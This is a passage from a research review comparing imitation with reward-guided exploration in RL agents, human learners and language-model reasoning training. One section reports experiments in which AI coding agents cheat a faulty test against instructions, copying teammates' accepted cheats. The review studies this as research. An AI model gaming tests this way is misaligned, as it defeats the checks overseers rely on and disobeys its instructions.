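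The same experiments show that changing the layout can be a misleading test for copying. Failure in a new layout shows that a policy is narrow, which can happen with or without copying. Ndousse and colleagues moved their agents to three new environments, each with new experts to watch: one with four goals, one with four rooms, and a maze. Agents trained by imitation scored below the original experts in all three, while the socially trained agents did much better by following the new experts. But the original experts also did badly with four goals and in the maze, even though they had learned from reward.

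Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, turned this task into a 3D world and made withdrawal part of the training. An expert, controlled by a simple program, came and went during each episode. To measure how much an agent relied on the expert, they compared its scores with the expert present throughout, present for the first half, and absent:

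$$\text{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Suppose the expert's own score, E, is 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 10 and 0, for a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. An agent that scores 20 every time has a CT of 0, because it doesn't need the expert.

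In a small, simple world, the agents first learned during training to follow the expert, and then to remember the route after it left. Eventually CT fell towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the correct order by experiment. They became more efficient than the expert, which was programmed to always pass through the centre of each goal, although touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert scored nothing. Over the whole training run, this is close to guided exploration, since the expert led the agents to rewards and they later stopped needing it.

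By contrast, the agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained in more complex worlds never became independent, because the researchers made the worlds harder as training went on, at a pace that kept CT between 0.75 and 0.85. The researchers then gave these agents a two-action test, in which an agent could earn points by visiting the goals in either direction round a cycle, and the expert demonstrated one direction. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle matched the direction the agent had seen. This is strong evidence that the demonstration determined the route, but both directions earned equal reward, so an agent guided by reward could also have followed the expert's direction.

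A wrong demonstration was more revealing. After the expert took a route that lost points and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. Within the episode, this is copying, because the agent follows the demonstration even when doing so loses reward. But the agent had learned to copy through reward, since its experts were nearly perfect throughout training and following them almost always earned reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest including unreliable experts in training. Anyone who describes an agent as guided or imitating therefore has to specify whether they mean how it changes over training or how it behaves within an episode.

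It is also unclear whether these agents memorised a path through the world or the order of the goals. Moving the goals when the expert leaves would show which, but Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't try it.

### A bias in the next choice or a change in value

Right after watching someone choose an option, a person may copy the choice without valuing the option any more than before. Watching may instead raise the value the person gives the option, which should also affect later choices. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) used mathematical models of human choice to distinguish these two possibilities in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*.

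Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which was more likely to win a point. On some trials they saw another player's choice but not whether it had won. A computer made these choices, though participants thought the other player was a fellow participant. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

Najar and colleagues fitted several models to the participants' choices. In the decision-bias model, an observed choice makes the learner more likely to choose that symbol next, but only the learner's own wins and losses change its value. In the value-shaping model, an observed choice d acts like a reward:

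$$Q(d)\leftarrow Q(d)+\alpha_i\,[1-Q(d)]$$

where α_i sets how strongly the observation counts. A further model had the learner work out what the other player valued.

Unlike earlier experiments, these sometimes gave participants several choices of their own in a row. If watching only biases the next choice, its effect should weaken by the second choice. Value shaping could reproduce how long the effect lasted, but the decision-bias models could not. When the other player was skilled, value shaping fitted best in two experiments with 24 and 44 participants, and it also fitted best in a third with 302. When the other player was bad in the first two experiments, a model that left out the player's choices fitted best. Participants apparently judged the player by how often they agreed with the player's choices, and they gave more weight to their own results than to the choices they saw.

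Decision bias resembles guided exploration because the demonstration changes what the learner tries, while reward alone sets the values. Value shaping, like SQIL, has an element of imitation because it treats the demonstrator's choice of an option as a reward in itself. Suppose a demonstrated option has an average reward of 0.5, another has an average reward of 0.6, α_i is 0.2, and the learning rate for the person's own results is 0.3. If the person sees one demonstration before each try, the value of the worse option settles between about 0.66 and 0.73, so the person keeps choosing it. Once the demonstrations stop, its value falls below 0.6 after about three more tries. Withdrawing the demonstrator would therefore reveal this kind of copying only if researchers observed more than one subsequent choice.

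A lasting change in value doesn't prove imitation, though. R2D3's demonstrations probably also raise the values of the expert's actions, but through the rewards in the recordings. Najar and colleagues hid the other player's results, so only the choice itself could have raised the value. They also point out that their task can't distinguish a change in an action's value from a lasting change in the tendency to choose it, because each decision is a single step.

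Other experiments with children show that watching can change values even when there is no action to copy. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes three- to five-year-olds who got a plastic disc for each correct answer, which at first did not improve their performance. The discs did improve it after the children saw others receive discs, without seeing what those others had done to earn them. By contrast, *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll became more likely to attack it themselves, although the adult was neither rewarded nor punished. Either a tendency to copy movements or a newly acquired value could explain this change in behavior.

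### Cheating in teams of AI agents

The same distinctions are harder to apply to language models that learn from what they read during a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In most conditions, the agents could read a file of teammates' earlier code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

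Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. These are some of its results in other conditions:

| What the agent saw | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work on file |
| An explanation of how code gets accepted, but no cheat | 44% | 6% with neither |
| Six honest teammates failing the faulty test, but no cheat | 14% | 0% with an empty file |
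| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% | 96% without the note |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% | None |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% | 32% after an empty file |
| A new problem, with only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% with notes from an agent that had seen an empty file |

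The 94% result is compatible with both copying and guidance, because the demonstrated method also worked. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so these agents weren't copying text, but they could still have been copying the general approach.

Copying can't explain why some agents cheated without seeing a cheat. Of the agents given only an explanation of how the system accepted code, 44% cheated, and seeing honest work fail also had some effect. These agents seem to have responded to information about what would succeed. In a comparison resembling a ghost display, Vaid showed agents a working cheat with no author. Cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the code to a successful teammate made no further difference. The social source did matter a little in another experiment, where all 84 agents used a cheat under a teammate's name, but 72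 of 84 used the same code when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

The effect of a rejected label is the hardest finding to interpret. An agent that simply copied would ignore the label, and one that cared only about acceptance should avoid a rejected method. Vaid's results fall in between. Most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, but an accepted label made copying much more likely, and the audit note reduced it by 28 percentage points. The labels clearly had an effect, though enough cheating remained that "little protection" is a fair description.

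A guided agent has a reason to use a rejected cheat. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, and the cheat passed a test that correct code could not. An agent may therefore have taken the method from the file and used it because it seemed to work when tested. Vaid offers a similar explanation and also suggests that acceptance acts as permission. A useful follow-up would show agents a cheat that fails when they run it. An agent that copied would use it anyway, like Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent on the wrong route.

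The carry-over of cheating to new problems was also limited. It was large only within one conversation, where the first problem was still in view, and it mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with notes. An agent that cheats again on a new problem must have picked up something broader than a particular solution, because the new problem needs new code. But many of the agents in the original conversation had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been continuing their own behaviour as much as their teammate's. In networks of 256 agents, where the files had no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, against 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

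The term "guided exploration" applies to these agents only by analogy. Vaid never retrained them, so no reward changed their weights or made a successful method more likely in later tasks. The teammates' work changed what an agent tried, and the agent could judge from the labels and visible tests what was likely to succeed. Models used that information differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

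## Expert solutions as guides for language models on hard problems

Expert solutions should help a language model most on problems it never solves, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails. How much the model copies the expert's text depends largely on where that text is used in training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's solution, which is behavioural cloning applied to language. LUFFY, from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds the solution to the model's own group of attempts as one more attempt. POPE (Qu and colleagues) puts part of the solution in the prompt and trains the model on its own continuation. ZPPO, from *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026), puts a correct and a wrong solution together in the prompt. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues,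 2026) samples attempts with help in the prompt, then applies the update to the original question without the help.

| Method | What training makes more likely | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every word of the expert's solution | Full |
| LUFFY | The expert's solution and the model's own correct attempts | Partial, and it fades as the model improves |
| POPE and ZPPO | The model's own correct attempts, given the help | No expert text as a target, but the model can copy from its prompt |
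| Off-Context GRPO | The model's own correct attempts at the original question | As above, with less credit for attempts that depended on the help |

### Fine-tuning on the expert's words

Qu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens each. The table gives scores on this hard set, which was also the training set, and on two recent mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

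| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on an expert opening and the model's own correct ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Reward only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

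The untrained model scores above zero because 128 failures in a row don't rule out an occasional success.

Fine-tuning on full solutions barely helped on the hard set and lowered the model's AIME score by 14 percentage points. Qu and colleagues attribute this to style, since people write solutions very differently from how the model reasons. Fine-tuning long enough to fit the solutions made the model memorise them, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style.

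Reward training didn't repair the damage from fine-tuning. A separate run started reward training from the model fine-tuned on expert openings and its own endings. That model's attempts had become too alike, and it learned to solve far fewer hard problems than the model trained with POPE.

Fine-tuning did much better in Yan and colleagues' experiments. They used about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these solutions raised its average on six mathematics tests from 19.0 to 44.1, close to the 45.5 it reached with reward training alone. Fine-tuning followed by reward training reached 48.2. DeepSeek-R1's solutions include the long working that people usually leave out, which probably makes them easier to learn from. The starting model was also much weaker at these tests, so fine-tuning could do less damage to its performance.

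But fine-tuning did narrow the model. On three tests outside mathematics, the fine-tuned model averaged 47.5, against 57.3 for the model trained on reward.

### LUFFY: the expert as one of eight attempts

LUFFY trains on eight attempts at each problem, seven by the model and one by DeepSeek-R1. It keeps only expert solutions with correct answers, so the expert's attempt always earns a reward of 1. LUFFY calculates advantages as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

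If the model fails all seven times, the group's average reward is 1/8, so the expert's attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of the model's attempts gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The training signal to copy the expert therefore weakens separately for each problem, as it does for each situation with the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues.

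The advantage only partly determines how hard training pushes on an expert token. Fine-tuning pushes equally hard on the log-probability of every expert token. LUFFY's first version multiplied this push by π, the probability the model already gave the token. The factor comes from a standard correction for training on someone else's text, which divides the model's probability by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 to avoid computing it, which left only π. As a result, the model mostly reinforced expert tokens it already favoured and neglected unfamiliar ones, and its attempts quickly became less varied.

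They fixed this with a shaping function, which replaces π in the objective with

$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1}$$

Differentiating gives the new weight on each token's log-probability, 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². Before multiplying by the advantage, the three weights compare as follows:

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Fine-tuning | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
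| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Shaping shifts the pressure to copy towards tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The pressure is strongest at a probability of 10%, where it is still only a quarter as strong as in fine-tuning.

Without shaping, the model averaged 44.4 on the six mathematics tests, slightly worse than with reward alone. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing a limit on the size of updates based on the model's own attempts raised it to 50.1. Outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8, so it avoided the drop in scores caused by fine-tuning but gained almost nothing over reward alone.

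LUFFY's benefit was clearest on a harder set of problems. Under ordinary training, which used only the model's own attempts, the reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed to zero, but it rose steadily with LUFFY.

### Is a similarity score of 44.8 guidance or copying?

Yan and colleagues gave each trained model 1,000 new problems and compared its solutions with DeepSeek-R1's. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The fine-tuned model scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and the model trained on reward alone 8.8.

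LUFFY is therefore about three quarters of the way from reward learning to fine-tuning, but BLEU probably exaggerates the distance. It penalises texts that are shorter than the reference, and models trained on reward alone tend to write much shorter solutions than DeepSeek-R1, so the score of 8.8 may be low partly because of length. A useful comparison would be the BLEU score between two of DeepSeek-R1's own solutions to the same problem. If that is about 60, the fine-tuned model is already close to the maximum.

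Partial copying is still the better description, because LUFFY trains the model to produce the expert's tokens, and the model's behaviour early in training looks like imitation. Its solutions grew towards the length of the expert's while its reward dipped, which learning from reward alone would not explain. The 1,000 problems were new, so the model can't have been reciting stored solutions and must have picked up the expert's way of writing and reasoning.

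Reward then changed what LUFFY had copied. On the mathematics tests, its solutions averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 for the fine-tuned model. When Yan and colleagues made the models choose their words more randomly, the fine-tuned model did worse, but LUFFY solved more problems within eight attempts, evidently because it had kept several workable approaches.

### POPE: the expert's opening and the model's ending

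POPE gives the model the opening of an expert's solution, and the model tries to finish it. Qu and colleagues choose the opening by testing evenly spaced cut-off points and taking the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. A longer opening would leave the model too little to work out for itself.

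Training uses equal numbers of guided prompts, which contain the prefix, and unguided prompts, which contain only the problem. It reinforces only the model's own tokens and rewards only correct final answers. The method resembles the demonstration resets that Salimans and Chen used in Montezuma's Revenge.

On the hard set, training with reward alone raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, so rare lucky successes were enough for the model to learn many of these problems. POPE raised it further to 42.5%, a smaller gain of about 25 more of the 256 problems. Its pass@1 was only two points higher than with reward alone.

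These scores are on the training problems, so a model could improve them by memorizing answers. But on HMMT, training with POPE also scored almost seven points higher than training with reward alone, which suggests that the model learned something more general too.

Guidance made a much bigger difference when the training set also contained easy problems. Adding 1,000 of them to reward-only training cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. When the training set included guided prompts as well as the easy problems, pass@1 was 14.0%. Qu and colleagues explain the drop as "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already produce reward while progress on the others stalls. They reproduced the effect with only two problems, finding that adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. Real training sets usually mix difficulties,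 so this result may matter more in practice than the comparison on hard problems alone.

Simpler ways to encourage exploration did not help. A bonus for less predictable text made the model's output increasingly random, and directly rewarding pass@k reduced the number of hard problems it solved.

### How success with a prefix carries over

The model gets no prefix at test time, so what it learns from guided prompts has to carry over to unguided ones. Qu and colleagues explain this transfer in two steps. The prefix puts the model in a promising state from which it can sometimes finish, and training with rewards makes it finish more reliably. After that, the model only needs to reach a similar state by itself.

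Reaching that state might still be difficult, because the model would rarely write the prefix itself. According to Qu and colleagues, the model's tendency to revisit earlier steps helps. When it rechecks the expert's opening or starts again in its own words, it passes through states much closer to those it reaches without help. Learning to succeed from those states then helps with unguided attempts too.

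To test this, they changed the instruction in the guided prompts, telling the model to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model became better at guided problems and worse at unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

A simpler description is that the model is trained on its own restatement of the prefix, though never on the prefix directly. If the model restates the expert's first idea and then gets the right answer, reward makes it more likely to write that idea again. When restatement is forbidden, this can't happen, and the model practises only the later parts of solutions. On this reading, POPE involves some copying, but the model restates the copied ideas in its own words, and reward reinforces them only if they lead to a correct answer.

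One worked example suggests that this copying is loose. The problem is to find the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions, and the expert proposes testing the powers of a small number in the prefix. After ordinary POPE training, the model, working without guidance, looked for extreme patterns of this kind but did not use the powers. After training with the restriction, it tried making all the numbers equal and then considered some standard inequalities. With ordinary training, the model apparently learned the prefix's general approach but not its specific construction, though a single problem can't show how typical that is.

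### ZPPO: a correct solution beside a wrong one

One kind of ZPPO prompt contains two candidate solutions, a correct one from a stronger model (the teacher) and a wrong one from the model in training (the student). The teacher shortens both, and the prompt presents them in random order without indicating which is correct. The student then writes its own solution and receives the usual reward. A second kind of prompt lists the student's wrong answers, marked as wrong, with the reasoning behind them.

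The student gets this help only on questions it fails more than half the time. The update still includes its attempts at the question without help. These questions recur until the student solves them at least half the time without help, or until newer questions replace them in storage.

Lee and colleagues compared ZPPO with distillation, which trains a student to match a teacher's text or its probabilities for each next token. The teacher had 27 billion parameters. All the training questions involved images, so the tests on text and video measure how well the learning generalised. The table gives the change in average score from the untrained student, in percentage points. The distillation figures are averages over two versions of the method. Every method in the table could revisit hard questions.

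| Student's parameters | Tests | Distillation | Reward only | ZPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Images | +0.9 | +4.5 | +9.3 |
| 0.8 billion | Text and video | −2.5 | +3.1 | +6.8 |
| 2 billion | Images | +0.9 | +2.4 | +5.2 |
| 2 billion | Text and video | −1.8 | +1.8 | +4.3 |

Distillation made the student models worse outside the training data, while ZPPO made them better. About 60% of that gap comes from training with reward, since reward alone also improved the text and video scores. The candidate prompts account for the rest. Doubling the number of attempts in reward-only training did not close the remaining gap.

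The benefit also carried over to plain training questions. Of the stored questions that the 2-billion-parameter student had failed on every attempt, it later reached the halfway mark without help on 28% under ZPPO, compared with 4% with reward alone.

Lee and colleagues also measured copying directly. They varied the candidates and asked another model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge how often the student had copied its solution from one of them. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter student, without the prompts that list wrong answers:

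| Help in the prompt | Attempts judged copied | Average on text tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| A correct and a wrong candidate, anonymous | 14% | 49.1 |
| The same, but not anonymous | 79% | 46.5 |
| Only the correct candidate | 87% | 46.3 |

When given only the correct candidate, the student answered 88% of these prompts correctly from the start, mostly by copying, and ended up worse on the text tests than with no help. An uninformative reward can explain part of this, because most groups produce no update when nearly every attempt succeeds, but a lack of updates wouldn't explain why the help did harm. The better explanation is that reward had taught the student to copy from its prompt, which doesn't help when the prompt contains only a question.

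Training on guided prompts can teach a model to copy even when the method keeps the expert's text out of the training target, because copying may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

### Off-Context GRPO: updating the original question

Agrawal and colleagues make the same point with a toy example. A model can use either a shortcut that always works with a hint and never without one, or a sound approach that sometimes works in both cases. Training on the hinted question favours the shortcut. POPE's equal mix of guided and unguided prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the shortcut would still succeed half the time, and the sound approach may succeed less often than that on a hard problem. A real model could also learn to tell the prompts apart and use the shortcut only when there is a hint, in which case guided practice would teach it nothing about the unguided problem.

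Their solution is to sample attempts with the hint but change how much each token counts. If x is the original question and g(x) is the question with the hint, the weight on token y_t is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),\,y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} is the text written so far. A token that the model would write only because of the hint gets a low weight. One that it would have written anyway keeps a weight of about 1.

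For whole solutions, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a correct attempt keeps p/q of its credit on average, where p is the model's success rate without the hint and q is its success rate with the hint. The penalty for a wrong attempt is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If p is 0.01 and q is 0.5, correct attempts keep 2% of their credit, so copying from the hint gets very little credit, and the penalty for wrong attempts nearly doubles.

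When p is almost zero, the correction gives almost no weight to successes with the hint, though the hint was added to produce them. The model would then learn mainly from its failures. The problem is less severe in practice because the method weights each token separately. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the hint, the whole solution is about 150 times less likely, but each token still has a weight of 0.99. The method that Agrawal and colleagues tested therefore gives guided successes more weight than the one in their proof, and it only approximates training on the original question.

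They tested it on problems that each model had failed 64 times. For help, they gave the model the shortest prefix of the solution, between 20% and 100% of its length, that produced a success in eight attempts. They also built their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL, a method from *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) by Setlur and colleagues. PrefixRL places the prefix at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had written it, and leaves those tokens out of the update. The table gives the average pass@1 on three sets of mathematics problems.

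| Model's parameters | Reward only | PrefixRL | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO did best at every model size, but it beat POPE by little more than a point. Agrawal and colleagues ran each method three times with the largest model and only once with the others. The advantage over POPE disappears at pass@16, where the two tied at 51.4% with the largest model and POPE was about a point ahead with the smallest.

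On the hard training problems, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 6.1% at pass@1 with POPE and 1.3% with Off-Context GRPO, although Off-Context GRPO did better on the tests. One would expect this if POPE gives full credit to successes that depend on the prefix, and the model learns from some of them only how to solve that particular problem.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models have trouble transferring what they learn from guided prompts. PrefixRL's results fit this conclusion, since the method did worse than reward-only training at the two smaller sizes. POPE's results fit less well, because its average pass@1 was slightly higher than that of reward-only training at both sizes.

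The correction seems necessary when updating the model on the original question. When it was removed and guided attempts were treated as ordinary answers to that question, the updates grew very large and the reward collapsed.

### Small models, checkable answers and missing comparisons

All of these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Size probably matters, since ZPPO's gain on image tests fell from 9.3 points for the smallest student to 2.8 for the largest, partly because the teacher could solve fewer of the questions that a larger student failed. A leading model may have no stronger teacher, and the solutions would then have to come from people.

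Most of the training problems were mathematical, and all had answers that software could check. Essays and legal advice have no such check, so reward would be a much less reliable way to tell which parts of an expert's work to keep. Qu and colleagues add that a prefix may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

The comparisons between methods are also incomplete. Qu and colleagues tried to include LUFFY but could not get it to train stably on their hard problems with human solutions. LUFFY was designed around DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the style of the human solutions may have made it unstable. That would be a disadvantage when only human solutions are available, but it doesn't show that POPE would outperform LUFFY with solutions from a stronger model.

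Lee and colleagues did get LUFFY to train, along with four published prefix methods and one of their own. On the text tests, all six did worse than training with reward alone. With the smallest student, they averaged 26.5 to 27.1, compared with 28.7 for reward alone. This conflicts with the gains that Qu and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues found from prefixes, perhaps because Lee and colleagues used smaller students or because they trained them on images and tested them on text. POPE was not among the six methods, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test LUFFY. Each team's own method came first in that team's comparison, so the ranking of the four approaches remains uncertain.

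## Which part of a demonstration does the guiding

The opening of an expert's solution to a mathematics problem can help a language model in several ways. It takes the model part of the way to the correct answer. It shows useful behaviours, such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach. The model would not have written this text itself, so the text may also help simply by moving the model away from its usual approaches. To tell these effects apart, researchers need demonstrations that lack one of them, such as a wrong solution full of careful checking, or an opening by a model too weak to solve the problem.

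### Habits first, reward second

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and received the same 250 steps of reward training on the game. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

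Even before this training, Qwen used four behaviours more often than Llama: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its score rose, while Llama showed little of either. But the two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama the behaviours and repeated the reward training.

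Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote Countdown solutions that used only the requested behaviours. Each dataset had 1,000 training examples. The models were fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, a step called priming, and then trained on reward.

| Priming dataset | Llama after reward training |
|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Large improvement, to about Qwen's level |
| Backtracking only | Large improvement |
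| Backtracking and verification | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and subgoal setting | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and backward chaining | Large improvement |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35%, as without priming |
| Meaningless placeholder text, as long as the all-behaviours examples | About 30–35%, as without priming |

The two controls without reasoning show that neither fine-tuning on the right format nor extra room to write helped by itself. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it already had.

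Gandhi and colleagues also made a version of the all-behaviours dataset that contained only wrong solutions. Llama did as well with it as with the correct ones. This is strong evidence that the correct answer didn't guide the model, although a wrong Countdown solution can still contain a lot of correct arithmetic and sensible checking, and may fail only because it never reaches the target.

It is harder to say which behaviour mattered most. All five behavioural datasets include backtracking, so the study can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it.

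After Llama was primed with examples of all four behaviours, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. The latter two persisted when the examples combined them only with backtracking, so their usefulness may depend on what else the model can do. A language model counted the behaviours, so the declines are less certain than the increases.

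A count can also fall while the behaviour continues. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reward training barely changed the average amount of backtracking, from 24.2 instances per solution to 23.9. But the model backtracked more in successful attempts and less in failed ones. This may be partly because it had started solving harder problems, which take more backtracking.

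The priming stage is itself imitation, since Llama learned to reproduce Claude's text. In the second stage, Llama trained without the examples, and reward alone determined what it kept. Gandhi and colleagues therefore showed that reward can select among copied sub-behaviours, whereas R2D3 had no copying stage.

Priming on Countdown might also have taught Llama more about the game than about any general habit. To check, Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the four behaviours. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups in the same format, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. After further training on the behaviour-rich documents, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen, while the other documents helped little. However, the instructions for rewriting the behaviour-rich group explicitly asked for the four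 behaviours, so these didn't come only from the web pages.

### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, had already found that wrong solutions could teach a model to reason. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct solutions from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those solutions, without a reward stage. They scored each model by its average over four mathematics tests.

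| Fine-tuning examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| "Wait" and similar phrases removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5 |

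Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than its content. The model tolerated a lot of false arithmetic, but not entirely random arithmetic. Shuffling a solution did more damage than most changes to its content, even though every check and correction was still there. Apparently, a check is useful as an example only when it follows what it checks.

The phrases that usually accompany these behaviours are not enough either. When Li and colleagues deleted about two thirds of the reasoning steps, the model learned to use words like "wait" 45 times as often as before, but its average score fell to 53.5, below its starting score.

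More recent work supports the finding about wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 22,222 correct solutions with fine-tuning on 25,778 wrong ones, all for the same 3,000 problems. The wrong solutions produced most of the improvement that the correct ones did, and the same was true in science and coding. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong solutions written by a stronger model can improve a model more than correct solutions written by people. It suggests that models learn more easily from text close to their own style, which fits Qu and colleagues' explanation of why human solutions made their model worse.

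These fine-tuning experiments measure what a model gains from copying, but not whether the copied material helps it explore afterwards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, added reward training and extended the work to eight kinds of puzzle. They trained a small Qwen model on reward, collected its solutions, and used either the correct or the wrong ones to prime a fresh copy. After reward training, the two kinds of priming changed performance in the same direction on every puzzle they could compare except one.

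For three of the puzzles, the researchers also built solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after reward training. In Arc-1D, the easiest puzzle, the model has to work out a rule for changing a row of coloured cells.

| Puzzle | No wrong turns | 1 | 2 (5 in Sudoku) | 3 (10 in Sudoku) |
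|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

More backtracking helps only if the puzzle needs it. Longer answers can't explain the whole pattern, because the small Qwen model's outputs on Countdown were similar in length with one wrong turn (796 tokens on average) and with three (745), but its score was 69.7% with one and 32.4% with three. The Sudoku results are less dependable. The same model scored 28.9% with five wrong turns and zero with either one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a real advantage to five.

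Cai and colleagues then paired each problem with the solution and answer to a different problem. Every example still showed well-formed backtracking, but reward training almost completely failed. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam seems to find the opposite. Small models trained from scratch on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar tasks.

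The conflict may arise because Cai and colleagues moved the final answers along with the reasoning, whereas Valmeekam describes only the intermediate steps as unrelated. Cai and colleagues' model therefore learned to answer a different question from the one it was given. A wrong answer may do little harm as long as the example still teaches the model to work on the given problem.

### The same test with search agents

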